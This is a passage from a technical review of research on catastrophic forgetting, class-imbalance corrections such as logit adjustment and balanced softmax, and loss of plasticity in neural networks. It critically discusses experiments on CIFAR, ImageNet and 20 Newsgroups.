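| Ramasesh and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 77.1 → 59.2 | not given → 75.9 |
| Trivedi and Melwani, CIFAR-100 | 54.8 → 0.0 | 61.6 → 46.8 |

In every case the probe recovers most of what the network seemed to have lost, but the reason for the network's failure differs. Davari et al. and Ramasesh et al. gave each group of classes its own output layer, so later classes could not push down the logits of earlier ones. The old output layer stayed fixed while the features it received changed. Davari et al. illustrate this with a network whose features only swap positions. Its accuracy would collapse even though no information would be lost.

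Trivedi and Melwani's result looks more like the logit example. Guessing among the ten old classes would give about 10%, so an accuracy of exactly zero suggests that the network assigned the old images to later classes. Their own probe lost almost 15 points, and a new output layer they trained in a separate run reached only 41.5%. They therefore go too far in concluding that forgetting erases no knowledge and only blocks access to it.

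The damage is greatest near the output. Trivedi and Melwani found that probes on the first three of the network's four blocks kept 100% to 104% of their earlier accuracy, while the probe on the last block kept 76%. When Ramasesh and colleagues reset blocks of layers to their state before the second task, resetting the top layers recovered much more accuracy than resetting the bottom ones. But early layers detect general patterns that a network could learn from almost any set of photographs. In Trivedi and Melwani's network, a probe on the first block was already more accurate than the network itself before any forgetting, so the probe's later accuracy is weak evidence that the network retained information about the old classes specifically.

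The probe that Ramasesh and colleagues used has the same weakness, because it could draw on early layers that had hardly changed, and it relied on them more after the network had forgotten. But as a control, they ran the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, and it reached only 42%, so the trained layers were contributing a good deal.

*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) instead looks for a linear map from the changed features back to the original ones. After two-stage training on CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet, this map restored most of the lost accuracy, but it restored all of it for only one of the training methods. For the others, some information had disappeared, or at least no linear readout could recover it.

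Misplaced boundaries account for a larger share of the lost accuracy when all classes share one output layer than when each group of classes has its own. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call the drop in ordinary accuracy shallow forgetting and the drop in probe accuracy deep forgetting. In one experiment they divided CIFAR-100 into four groups of 25 classes, replayed 5% of the old images and forced the network to use only ten features. Shallow forgetting was 52 points and deep forgetting 26 with a single output layer, compared with 18 and 15 when each group had its own. Across their other experiments, replaying a small set of stored images protected the features well but the output layer much less. They attribute this to the network mapping the few stored images of a class to nearly the same point. Many boundaries then separate the stored images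 perfectly, but most of them cut through the wider spread of images that weren't stored.

They argue that without replay, the network eventually handles images of old classes like images it was never trained on. The signal that still separates the old classes lies in directions of feature space that training no longer uses, where weight decay, a routine shrinking of all weights, slowly erases it. At the settings they used for CIFAR-100 split into ten groups, their formula predicts that about 15% of that signal is lost over 200 passes through one group.

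### Does a good probe score mean that the network remembers?

The strongest challenge to the optimistic reading comes from Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*. A probe can do fairly well on classes that the network has never trained on, because features learned from other images are useful too. Hess and colleagues therefore compare the loss with what the network had gained in the first place. Write $a_{\text{before}}$ for the accuracy on a task just before the network trains on it, $a_{\text{after}}$ for the accuracy just afterwards, and $a_{\text{later}}$ for the accuracy once the network has trained on further tasks. Relative forgetting is the share of the gain that has disappeared by then:

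$$\frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{later}}}{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}.$$

If probe accuracy on a task rises from 70% to 85% during training and later falls to 72%, the absolute loss is only 13 points, but relative forgetting is 87% because 13 of the 15 points gained are lost. On a sequence of 19 tasks with five classes each, the features lost nearly everything they had gained from each task except the first few, much as the output did.

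To explain the exception, Hess and colleagues trained more networks on the same sequence with one task left out. Immediately after a task, a network that had trained on it had a probe accuracy 12 to 23 points higher than one that had skipped it. By the end of the sequence, the advantage was between 0.1 and 2.3 points for each of the first nine tasks. The network had kept almost nothing from a task that the other tasks could not also supply. A probe may therefore still classify dogs correctly after the network has lost what it learned only from dogs.

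Losing learned features also affects later learning. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task and trained a probe on the combined features of all the copies. Excluding gains from the first task, the combined features improved accuracy on an unseen task by 27.4%, compared with 9.3% for the single network that kept overwriting its features.

The absolute probe score is more useful in practice if the old training data are still available, because it shows how much accuracy a new output layer could restore. The relative measure is better evidence of what the network retained from the old classes. Most of these experiments used groups of equal size, so neither measure's results apply exactly to head and tail classes. Training on a large head gives the network time to learn good general features, and a tail of a few hundred images may be too small to replace or refresh them.

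In the closest comparison, Davari and colleagues trained first on ImageNet and then on about 5,400 indoor scenes, 6,000 birds and 2,000 flowers. Accuracy on ImageNet fell steeply, while probe accuracy fell much less. However, a large first stage does not guarantee that the features will survive. In *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, Kim and Han (2023) retrained the output layer on all of ImageNet after each stage. Hess and colleagues cite their work as a case of severe feature forgetting in networks that had started with half of the dataset.

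### Common and rare classes in sequence: the 20 Newsgroups experiment

Molahasani and colleagues tested the complete sequence, common classes first and rare classes second, on text. They took posts from 20 online discussion groups and removed headers, footers and quotations. They then reduced the classes to an imbalance factor of 100, so that the largest had 377 training documents and the smallest three or four. The ten head classes had 1,593 documents in all and the ten tail classes 136. The model was a pretrained language network with a new output layer. It went through the documents of each stage 15 times, and all sequential runs used a learning rate four times as high for the tail as for the head. The test set had 7,532 documents, and the scores are average accuracies per class:

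| Training | Head | Tail | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, with equal class sizes | 77.4 | 66.2 | 71.8 |
| Joint, long-tailed | 81.5 | 33.2 | 57.4 |
| Sequential, no protection | 0.0 | 32.8 | 16.4 |
| Sequential, with distillation and replay | 79.2 | 41.7 | 60.5 |
| Sequential, with gradient projection and replay | 77.4 | 44.7 | 61.1 |

At 32 documents per batch, the tail stage took only about 75 updates. Without protection against forgetting, these updates reduced accuracy on every head class to zero and did not improve accuracy on the tail. The tail should have become easier, because a model that no longer recognizes any head class is in effect choosing among ten classes instead of 20. The zero scores are consistent with falling head logits, but Molahasani and colleagues did not retrain the output layer, so the experiment doesn't show how much information the features had lost.

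The protected runs kept most of the head accuracy and beat joint training on the tail by 8.5 and 11.5 points. Distillation penalizes the model when its outputs drift from those of a frozen copy, and gradient projection removes the parts of an update that would disturb old features. It is hard to attribute the whole improvement to these methods, because both runs also replayed up to 50 documents per head class, about 490 in total. That is nearly a third of the head data and more than three times the size of the tail. The largest class in the mixture was only about 15 times the size of the smallest, so the tail may have gained simply from a more even balance. A run with replay alone would have settled this, but the paper does not report one, and it leaves tests with more random seeds to future work.

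In the run with gradient projection, the output layer was exempt from the projection, so only replay directly protected the logits for the common classes. Even so, accuracy on those classes fell by only four points. Accuracy on the rare classes remained more than 21 points lower than with equal class sizes. Most of that gap is probably due to missing documents, which no method of protecting the common classes can replace.

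## Why joint training neglects rare classes, and what correcting it costs the common ones

In joint training, the common classes appear in every batch, so the network is unlikely to forget them. It may instead neglect the rare classes, because they contribute so little to each update. Methods that correct the imbalance usually raise accuracy on rare classes but lower it on common ones. The size of that drop depends largely on whether a method only moves the decision boundaries or also improves the features.

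### How head examples dominate the gradient

Write $\varepsilon$ for the share of the training examples that belong to tail classes. The average loss over the dataset is a weighted mean of the head loss and the tail loss, and the same holds for its gradient:

$$L = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_H + \varepsilon\,L_T, \qquad g = (1-\varepsilon)\,g_H + \varepsilon\,g_T.$$

In CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor (IF) of 100, the 30 classes with fewer than 20 images each make up about 3% of the training images, while the 35 classes with more than 100 images each make up 81%. Those 30 rare classes make up 30% of the balanced test set, so training gives them about a tenth of the weight that testing does.

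A joint step can even make the network worse on the tail. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, worked out when this happens with two classes. Let $u_H = (1-\varepsilon)g_H$ and $u_T = \varepsilon g_T$ be the contributions of the common and the rare class to the total gradient, and $\alpha$ the angle between them. A small step lowers the loss on the rare class only if

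$$1 + \frac{\lVert u_H\rVert}{\lVert u_T\rVert}\cos\alpha > 0.$$

If the two classes' contributions to the gradient have the same length, a small update lowers the rare class's loss unless they point in exactly opposite directions. If the common class's contribution is 60 times as long, the angle between them must stay below about 91 degrees. A slight conflict that would be harmless in balanced data is then enough to raise the rare class's loss.

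In one experiment by Francazi and colleagues, the common class had 60 times as many training images as the rare one, and every step used the gradient of the whole dataset. During the first pass, accuracy on the common class rose to 100% and accuracy on the rare class dropped to zero. Rare-class accuracy recovered only after the common class's gradient had become small, and they expect this delay to grow in proportion to the imbalance. The early drop occurs because an untrained network gets some rare images right by chance and stops doing so once it gives every image the same label, so it doesn't reflect a loss of knowledge.

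Dividing each class's gradient by its own length before adding the two removed the drop. The network then needed about 200 passes to exceed the best result that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500. The remedy works less well with small batches, where the rare class's gradient is an average over very few images and often points in a poor direction, which rescaling does not correct. Batches with equal numbers of images from each class prevented the drop in all the experiments.

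The imbalance in class sizes matters most at the start of training. Later, the ratio between the classes' gradient lengths changes because it also depends on how difficult each class is and how well the network has learned it. Francazi and colleagues see this as a weakness of methods that weight classes by their number of examples throughout training.

### How close joint training ends to a head-only solution

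Molahasani and colleagues studied where joint training ends up rather than how it gets there. They compared the weights $\theta^*$ that minimize the loss on the full dataset with the weights $\theta_H^*$ that minimize it on the head classes alone, and proved that

$$\lVert \theta^* - \theta_H^* \rVert = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{IF}}}\right).$$

The simplest version of the theorem assumes that the loss is convex, so that it has no separate valleys, and that training adds a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on large weights. All head classes have the same size, and so do all tail classes. The average head loss and the average tail loss never differ by more than a constant $M$. The proof has three steps:

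1. With $k_H$ head classes and $k_T$ tail classes, the tail's share of the data is $\varepsilon = k_T/(k_H\,\mathrm{IF} + k_T)$, which shrinks like $1/\mathrm{IF}$.
2. The full loss and the head loss differ by $\varepsilon\,|L_T - L_H|$, so by at most $\varepsilon M$ at any setting of the weights.
3. Because of the penalty, moving a distance $d$ away from the minimum of either objective raises that objective by at least $\mu d^2/2$. Apply this to both objectives, with $d$ the distance between their minima, and add the results. The two increases come to at least $\mu d^2$, but they cannot exceed $2\varepsilon M$, since the objectives are never more than $\varepsilon M$ apart. Hence $d \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon M/\mu}$.

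Raising the IF from 10 to 1,000 therefore lowers the bound by a factor of about ten. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so for these networks Molahasani and colleagues assume instead that, near the minima of the head loss, the distance to the nearest minimum is at most a constant times the square root of the excess loss. This assumption gives the same rate. They also extend the result to class sizes that decay exponentially, as in CIFAR-100-LT. If the more common half of these classes counts as the head, the bound shrinks much more slowly, as $\mathrm{IF}^{-1/4}$, because the classes just below the cutoff are almost as large as those just above it.

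They tested the prediction by training logistic regression, which has a convex loss, on long-tailed sets of handwritten digits and plotting the distance between the two solutions against $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{IF}}$. A straight line accounted for at least 97% of the variation ($R^2 \ge 0.97$), and for at least 98% with a deep network on CIFAR-100, with or without a penalty on large weights.

The good fit supports the general trend more than the exact exponent. In logistic regression, both the losses and the gradients are bounded, so a standard argument limits the distance to a multiple of $\varepsilon$ itself, and for very large imbalance factors the distance must shrink at least as fast as $1/\mathrm{IF}$. More importantly, we can't tell from a short distance in weight space what is wrong with the tail. A model trained on the head alone gets every tail image wrong, but changing a few biases in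 the output layer might correct many of those errors. The theorem is consistent with poor tail features and also with good features and a badly placed decision boundary.

### Does joint training also forget the tail?

The results so far describe rare classes that the network learns late or poorly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing Long-Tailed Learning via Loss Landscape Geometry* that joint training also makes a network forget rare classes it had already learned. They trained on CIFAR-100-LT with balanced contrastive learning (BCL), which pulls together the features of images in the same class, pushes apart those of different classes and compensates for class size. During training, they scored each class by how far its features lay from those of other classes and how tightly its features clustered.

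For the tail classes, this feature quality rose steeply, peaked at epoch 120 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then fell. For the head classes, it improved and remained more stable. The score depends only on the features, so a change in the output layer cannot directly explain the fall. If Chen and colleagues are right, the roles in forgetting are reversed here, and learning the head classes overwrites what the model learned about the tail classes, even though tail images never disappear from training.

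They attribute this to different classes having different best weights. A network trained only on the tail ended in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Joint training ended some distance away, where small changes sharply increase the tail loss. They also measured how closely each class's gradient matched the whole batch's gradient during plain training on CIFAR-10-LT. The similarity declined after 50 epochs for the two rarest classes, which they interpret as a shrinking contribution from the tail.

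Overfitting could produce much of the same evidence. Once a network has memorized its five photographs of pangolins, their gradient becomes small and makes up little of the batch's gradient. Overfitting should lower feature quality only on new images, whereas forgetting should lower it on the training images too. The peak at epoch 120 also comes from one method on one dataset, so it is better evidence that tail features can decline in joint training than that they usually do.

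### Logit adjustment

Some of the low accuracy on rare classes comes from the network's preference for common ones, not from its features. When 99% of the training images show dogs, a network that estimates probabilities correctly will answer "dog" in doubtful cases. That answer will usually be right on similar data, but the same preference causes errors on a balanced test set.

Bayes' rule shows how to remove it. Write $\pi_y$ for the share of class $y$ in the training data, its prior. The probability of the class given an image $x$ is

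$$p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid y)\,\pi_y}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

Now suppose that the test data contain the same kinds of images within each class, but all $K$ classes equally often. Then $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same and $1/K$ takes the place of $\pi_y$, so that

$$p_{\text{bal}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_y}.$$

The logits are logarithms of the probabilities, up to a constant that all classes share. Dividing by the prior therefore means subtracting its logarithm from the logit:

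$$f_y^{\text{adj}}(x) = f_y(x) - \log \pi_y.$$

This method is called logit adjustment, and *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) credits it to Menon and colleagues (2021). If the test data have a different known mix of classes, one adds the logarithm of each class's share in that mix, as *Prior2Posterior* (2024) explains. With two classes, the adjustment is the same as moving the threshold at which the predicted class changes, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) also notes.

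For example, a head class might have a prior of 0.99 and a tail class a prior of 0.01. The features of one tail-class image are 20 times as likely in the tail class as in the head class. The features of one head-class image also happen to be more likely in the tail class, by a factor of two.

| | Tail image, evidence 20 to 1 for the tail | Head image, evidence 2 to 1 for the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of tail to head before adjustment | 20 to 99 | 2 to 99 |
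| Probability of the tail class | 17% | 2% |
| Answer | head (wrong) | head (right) |
| Odds of tail to head after adjustment | 20 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Probability of the tail class | 95% | 67% |
| Answer | tail (right) | tail (wrong) |

The adjustment corrects the error on the tail image but causes one on the head image. How many errors it corrects and causes overall depends on how well the features separate the classes. Suppose the evidence is a single number, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of 0 for head images and 3 for tail images. Before adjustment, the network classifies 99.9% of head images and 49% of tail images correctly. Afterwards, it classifies 93.3% of each correctly. Mean accuracy on a balanced test rises from about 74% to 93%. On data with the training set's 99-to-1 mix, accuracy falls from 99.4% to 93.3%, so the adjustment is harmful if the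 model will be used on that mix.

None of this is forgetting, because the network's weights have not changed and adding $\log\pi_y$ back to each logit restores every earlier answer. Only the decision boundary has moved. The ranking of images from most head-like to most tail-like is also unchanged, so the network can still tell the two classes apart exactly as well as before.

If training has changed the weights, it is harder to tell whether accuracy dropped because the decision boundary moved or because the model lost knowledge. If adding a separate constant to each class's logit restores the old accuracy, the features and most of the output layer must still be intact. If it doesn't, a linear probe can show whether the features still separate the classes, and probes on earlier checkpoints can show whether they ever did. Constants that restore accuracy on common classes but lower it on rare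 ones show only that the boundary can move back, so the comparison should include accuracy on both.

Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that logit adjustment minimizes the average error per class in the ideal case where the network's probabilities are exact. Real networks are often overconfident, and *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that the adjusted predictions are unbiased only if the original probabilities are right for the training distribution. Suppose a network's logits are all twice as large as they should be. If the head class has a prior of 0.99 and the tail class 0.01, adjustment should move a tail image with evidence of 5 to 1 in its favor to the tail class. But the doubled logits put the head ahead by 6.0 instead of 3.0, and the adjustment subtracts only 4.6 from that lead, so the image is still classified as head. Class frequencies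 may also be a poor measure of the bias the network has learned, so *Prior2Posterior* estimates that bias from the model's own predictions.

In practice, the gains are useful but limited. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, Molahasani and colleagues list 42.0% overall accuracy for logit adjustment, compared with 38.3% for plain training. Federated versions must also account for each client's own class frequencies.

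### Balanced softmax and retraining the output layer

The same correction can go into training. Balanced softmax adds $\log\pi_c$ to every logit inside the loss and leaves it out at test time:

$$\ell_{\text{BS}}(x,y) = -\log\frac{\pi_y\, e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{c}\pi_c\, e^{f_c(x)}}.$$

*Class Instance Balanced Learning for Long-Tailed Classification* (2023) writes the formula with the class counts $n_c$ instead of the priors, which gives the same loss. Because the formula already accounts for the priors, the logits don't have to encode the preference for common classes.

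Suppose a network gives a head class and a tail class equal logits on 99 head images and one tail image. With ordinary cross-entropy, the tail image pushes the tail logit up by 0.5 and each head image pushes it down by 0.5, for a total downward push of 49.5. With balanced softmax, the tail image pushes it up by 0.99 and each head image pushes it down by only 0.01, so the total downward push is 0.99 and cancels the upward one. *Long-Tail Temporal Action Segmentation with Group-wise Temporal Logit Adjustment* (2024) describes the same mechanism as a margin for each class that moves the decision boundary away from the tail.

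A model trained with balanced softmax should not need its logits adjusted again after training, and *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (2024) calls the second correction redundant. However, balanced softmax changes the gradients that reach the feature extractor, which an adjustment after training does not do. A plain model and a balanced-softmax model can therefore differ in their features as well as their decision boundary.

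Retraining the output layer keeps the two apart. One first trains the whole network, then freezes the feature extractor and trains only the output layer on batches in which all classes appear equally often. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, tested how much accuracy this adds to a network already trained with balanced softmax. They trained each network for 200 epochs, froze its features and retrained the output layer for 40 more, so the features are the same before and after retraining. They also tested the older version, which starts from plain cross-entropy. The table gives their accuracies in percent for the many, medium and few groups, averaged over three runs, with an IF of 100 for the two CIFAR datasets. Places-LT is a long-tailed collection of photographs of scenes.

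| Dataset | Plain training | Plain, then retrained | Balanced softmax | Balanced softmax, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 89.6 / 70.3 / 53.4 | 87.7 / 72.4 / 62.2 | 88.8 / 72.0 / 64.3 | 87.3 / 74.1 / 70.2 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 65.9 / 36.2 / 9.9 | 64.7 / 39.3 / 14.8 | 61.9 / 40.4 / 19.9 | 57.2 / 41.0 / 25.1 |
| ImageNet-LT | 68.8 / 47.0 / 22.4 | 65.2 / 50.5 / 32.5 | 63.6 / 51.4 / 38.2 | 54.5 / 48.5 / 45.1 |
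| Places-LT | 39.2 / 18.5 / 6.6 | 39.0 / 25.3 / 13.7 | 36.8 / 27.5 / 18.6 | 26.2 / 30.5 / 28.4 |

After balanced softmax, retraining raised accuracy on the few group by 5 to 10 points on these datasets. It lowered accuracy on the many group by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10-LT, 4.7 on CIFAR-100-LT, 9.1 on ImageNet-LT and 10.6 on Places-LT. Overall accuracy improved slightly on three of the four datasets and fell by 1.6 points on ImageNet-LT. Because the features were frozen, the drop on common classes again comes from changes in the decision boundaries. Anyone who keeps a copy of the old output layer, which has only 6,400 weights for CIFAR-100-LT, can restore the old accuracy at any time.

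The first correction reduces accuracy on common classes much less than the second. When Terven and colleagues retrained the output layer after plain training, accuracy on ImageNet-LT rose 10.1 points for the few group and fell 3.7 points for the many group. On Places-LT, the few group gained 7.1 points and the many group lost only 0.3. The decision boundary starts too far into the tail classes' side, so moving it back corrects many tail images before it misclassifies many head images.

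The second correction also goes further than a balanced test requires. Terven and colleagues retrained on balanced batches but kept the training priors in the loss. Balanced batches already remove the preference for common classes, so the priors correct for it a second time. If retraining reached its optimum in the example with priors of 0.99 and 0.01, the network would call an image "head" only if the evidence for the head exceeded 99 to 1. Forty epochs with a small step size probably stop well short of that, but the common classes still had the lowest accuracy of the three groups on Places-LT. Terven and colleagues did not test retraining with equal priors in the loss, which might have preserved more accuracy on the common classes.

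Their group scores are also not directly comparable with those of other papers. On CIFAR-100-LT, ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, the group scores average to the reported overall accuracy if each group holds about a third of the classes. With the usual cut-offs, the CIFAR-100-LT scores would give an overall accuracy about one point higher than reported.

Terven and colleagues also tried to improve the boundaries by adding artificial examples, each placed between a training image and the class that the network was most likely to confuse it with. On CIFAR-100-LT, this lowered accuracy on the few group from 25.1% to 20.7%. The network is usually most likely to confuse a rare class with a common one, and they think that the artificial examples pulled the rare class's output weights toward the common classes.

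### Do tail gains have to cost head accuracy?

With two classes and fixed features, moving the boundary toward the head cannot improve accuracy on the head. Better features can help both classes, because fewer images fall where the classes overlap. In the bell-curve example, moving the two centers from 3 to 4 standard deviations apart would raise the balanced accuracy from 93.3% to 97.7% for both classes.

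A comparison by Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-100-LT at an IF of 100 includes both kinds of method:

| Method | Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 65.2 | 37.1 | 9.1 |
| LDAM-DRW | 61.5 | 41.7 | 20.2 |
| BCL | 67.2 | 53.1 | 32.9 |
| BCL with the two terms of Chen and colleagues | 67.3 | 54.9 | 34.9 |

LDAM-DRW requires the network to get rare classes right by a larger margin and gives their examples more weight late in training. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) gives this margin as inversely proportional to the fourth root of the class size, so at an IF of 100, the smallest class has a margin about 3.2 times that of the largest. Compared with plain training, LDAM-DRW gained 11.1 points on the few group but lost 3.7 on the many group, while BCL gained 23.8 points on the few group and two on the many group.

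A method that can change the features therefore doesn't have to trade accuracy on common classes for accuracy on rare ones. But the table does not show how much of the improvement comes from how BCL handles imbalance, because published methods also differ in how long they train and how they vary the training images. Terven and colleagues list a published overall accuracy of 50.8% for balanced softmax on this dataset, but their own runs reached 40.7%. Even with the same loss, other training details can apparently change accuracy by about ten percentage points.

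Plain training is also a weak baseline for accuracy on common classes. When Chen and colleagues added their own two terms to it, accuracy on the many group rose to 71.8%, while the few group stayed at 9.7%. Compared with this model, the one in the last row of the table is 4.5 points less accurate on common classes and 25.2 points more accurate on rare ones. That is an excellent trade-off on a balanced test.

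The two terms address the decline in tail features that Chen and colleagues observed. Grouped preservation keeps the weights close to settings that worked well for each group of classes:

1. For every class, the method stores the weights of the feature extractor from the epoch in which that class had its best feature quality so far.
2. It sorts classes with similar stored weights into groups and averages the stored weights within each group $j$, which gives $\theta_j^*$. Four groups worked best.
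3. While the network trains on group $g$, a penalty discourages it from moving away from the averages of all the other groups:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{j\ne g}\frac{1}{|G_j|}\sum_i F_{j,i}\,\bigl(\theta_i-\theta^*_{j,i}\bigr)^2.$$

Here $|G_j|$ is the size of group $j$, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $F_{j,i}$ estimates how important weight $i$ is to group $j$. The idea of estimating importance this way comes from elastic weight consolidation, a method for preserving performance on earlier tasks.

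The flatness term builds on an existing technique, sharpness-aware minimization, which shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest and then lowers the loss at the shifted point. Training thereby favors flat regions. On long-tailed data the direction depends mostly on the head, so Chen and colleagues compute the gradient $g_j$ of each group and subtract the part that lies along the gradient $g$ of the whole dataset:

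$$\hat g_j = g_j - \frac{g_j\cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g.$$

The method then shifts the weights along $\hat g_j$. In tests, the full method reached an overall accuracy of 53.2% with this direction and 52.1% with the ordinary one. Accuracy dropped to 46.4% when the weights were shifted only along the part that the method normally subtracts.

Adding the preservation term to BCL raised accuracy on the few group by 0.3 points, adding the flatness term raised it by 1.2, and adding both raised it by 2.0. Overall accuracy rose by 1.3 points. That is a small improvement given the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about one point when Terven and colleagues trained with balanced softmax on the same dataset.

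Adding preservation to plain training gives more direct evidence about whether the network forgets its rare classes. It raised accuracy on the many group from 65.2% to 71.1%, but on the few group only from 9.1% to 9.3%. If the network had learned the rare classes well and then forgotten them, protecting the earlier weights should have helped them much more. The features may have improved, with the uncorrected boundary hiding the gain. Applying logit adjustment to that model would show whether they did. If they did not, it is more likely that plain training never learned most of these classes well.

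Even the best method in the comparison is more than 30 points less accurate on the few group than on the many group. One reason is that, with so few examples, the boundary depends heavily on which images happened to be in the training set. *OSDTW* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this as a trade-off between variance and bias. If head and tail share more layers, the plentiful head data make the weights of those layers less dependent on chance, but the shared weights may suit the tail less well than separate weights would. The method estimates both effects and uses the estimates to choose how many layers to share and how much weight to give each group.

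Scarce data can also teach a network the wrong features. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a network trained on the full CIFAR-100 with one trained on CIFAR-100-LT, using heat maps that show which parts of an image contribute most to a class's logit. For the same images, the two networks' maps were very similar for head classes but much less similar for tail classes. This difference doesn't necessarily make the tail-class maps worse, but the paper's examples suggest that the network trained on CIFAR-100-LT often relies on the background. In a photograph of a speedboat, a tail class, it responded to the ocean around the boat. Moving the decision boundary in favor of speedboats would not correct this, and the network would label more pictures of open sea as speedboats.

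## How networks lose the ability to learn new classes

A network may learn a rare class badly because it has few examples of it. If the class also arrives late, a method that protects the common classes may block the weight changes that the new class needs. Long training may also have left the network less able to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. All three problems lower accuracy on rare classes, but the first calls for more images, the second for weaker protection of the common classes, and the third for restoring the network's ability to learn.

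A network trained on the head classes may learn the tail classes poorly because there are too few tail images, because its protection against forgetting holds it back, or because it has lost plasticity. Comparing it with a freshly initialized network helps to tell these causes apart. Both are trained on the same tail images and scored on the tail classes alone, so that the old network gains no advantage from forgetting the head. If both do equally badly, there are probably too few images. If the old network does worse but catches up when its protection is turned off, the protection was the obstacle. A gap that remains without protection suggests loss of plasticity. A good result for the old network is harder to interpret, because features learned from thousands of head images may help it with the tail and hide some loss of plasticity.

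### Failing to fit and failing to generalize

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, distinguish a declining ability to fit new training data from a declining ability to do well on unseen data. A healthy network can usually memorize five photographs of pangolins, so a shortage of examples alone would produce high training accuracy and low test accuracy. If the network can't fit the five photographs even when it trains only on rare classes, something other than the shortage must be wrong.

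A network can reach high training accuracy and still generalize poorly, however. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on part of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs and then on the full dataset for another 70. With ordinary training, these networks did worse on test images than networks trained on the full dataset from the start. This effect, which they call primacy bias, appeared after only one change of data, while failures to fit the training data typically appear after dozens or hundreds of changes. Poor generalization is therefore the more plausible danger when training has one stage on common classes and one on rare classes, although the experiment added new images of the same classes rather than new classes.

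### The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 experiments

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) is the founding demonstration of plasticity loss in modern networks. Its first test, Continual ImageNet, paired up 1,000 ImageNet classes to make a long sequence of two-class tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and was tested on 200 others. The tasks did not get harder over time, so falling accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

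The networks got up to 88% of test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy at every step size shown had dropped close to or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Dohare and colleagues reset the output layer at the start of each task, so the damage must have been in the layers below it.

Their second test added the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time, with 450 training images per class. The network kept training on all earlier classes, which largely rules out forgetting as an explanation for any loss of accuracy. Accuracy would fall anyway as the number of classes grows, so they compared the network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The incrementally trained network was better at first, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.

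Dohare and colleagues found no correlation between when a class arrived and how accurate the network was on it. In this experiment, therefore, loss of plasticity did not affect late classes more than early ones, and low accuracy on a late class is weak evidence that the network has lost plasticity. They also note that loss of plasticity may not occur when there are few tasks.

### Five proposed causes

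Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. When a unit outputs zero, the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero. If it outputs zero for every image, those weights stop changing, and the network has one fewer unit to learn with. Dohare and colleagues counted these "dead" units over a sequence of 800 tasks, each with the pixels of 60,000 handwritten digits shuffled in a new way. At one step size, up to 25% of the units were dead by the end.

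Growing weights can slow learning even when all units are active. In networks with normalization layers, multiplying the weights $\theta$ by a constant $c$ may leave the output unchanged, but it divides the gradient by $c$. Doubling the weights therefore halves each step of gradient descent, and relative to the doubled weights, the step is only a quarter as large. For a learning rate $\eta$, Lyle and colleagues accordingly define the effective learning rate as

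$$\tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}.$$

If rescaling a network's weights $\theta$ doesn't change its output, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so by Pythagoras every step makes them longer unless something shrinks them again. As the weights grow, the effective learning rate falls. For optimizers such as Adam, which largely cancel the size of the gradient, the effective learning rate is the nominal rate divided by $\lVert\theta\rVert$. *SingularClip* (2026) describes how this decay can eventually stall learning.

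A third candidate is falling feature rank, meaning that the units of a layer increasingly duplicate one another. To measure it, one collects the features of many images in a matrix, computes its singular values and divides each by their sum, which gives shares $p_k$. The effective rank is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Bigr).$$

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. A network can solve its current task well with a few strong features, but the output layer then has few distinct features to combine when the next task starts.

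Changes in the curvature of the loss can hinder learning in two ways. If the loss on the new data curves very sharply in some direction, a step of ordinary size overshoots the minimum. If the loss has become almost flat in most directions, few weight changes affect the loss on the new task. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) attributes loss of plasticity to this flattening.

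Finally, the optimizer's running averages can be out of date. Adam keeps one average of the gradient and one of its square, and sets the step size by dividing the first by the square root of the second. Suppose the gradients were almost zero at the end of the old task and then jump to a constant new value. At the usual settings, the first average catches up much faster than the second, and within about a dozen updates the steps are more than six times their normal size. If the old gradients were much larger than the new ones, the steps are too small instead, and the divisor takes about 1,400 updates to halve. Resetting the optimizer when the task changes avoids both problems.

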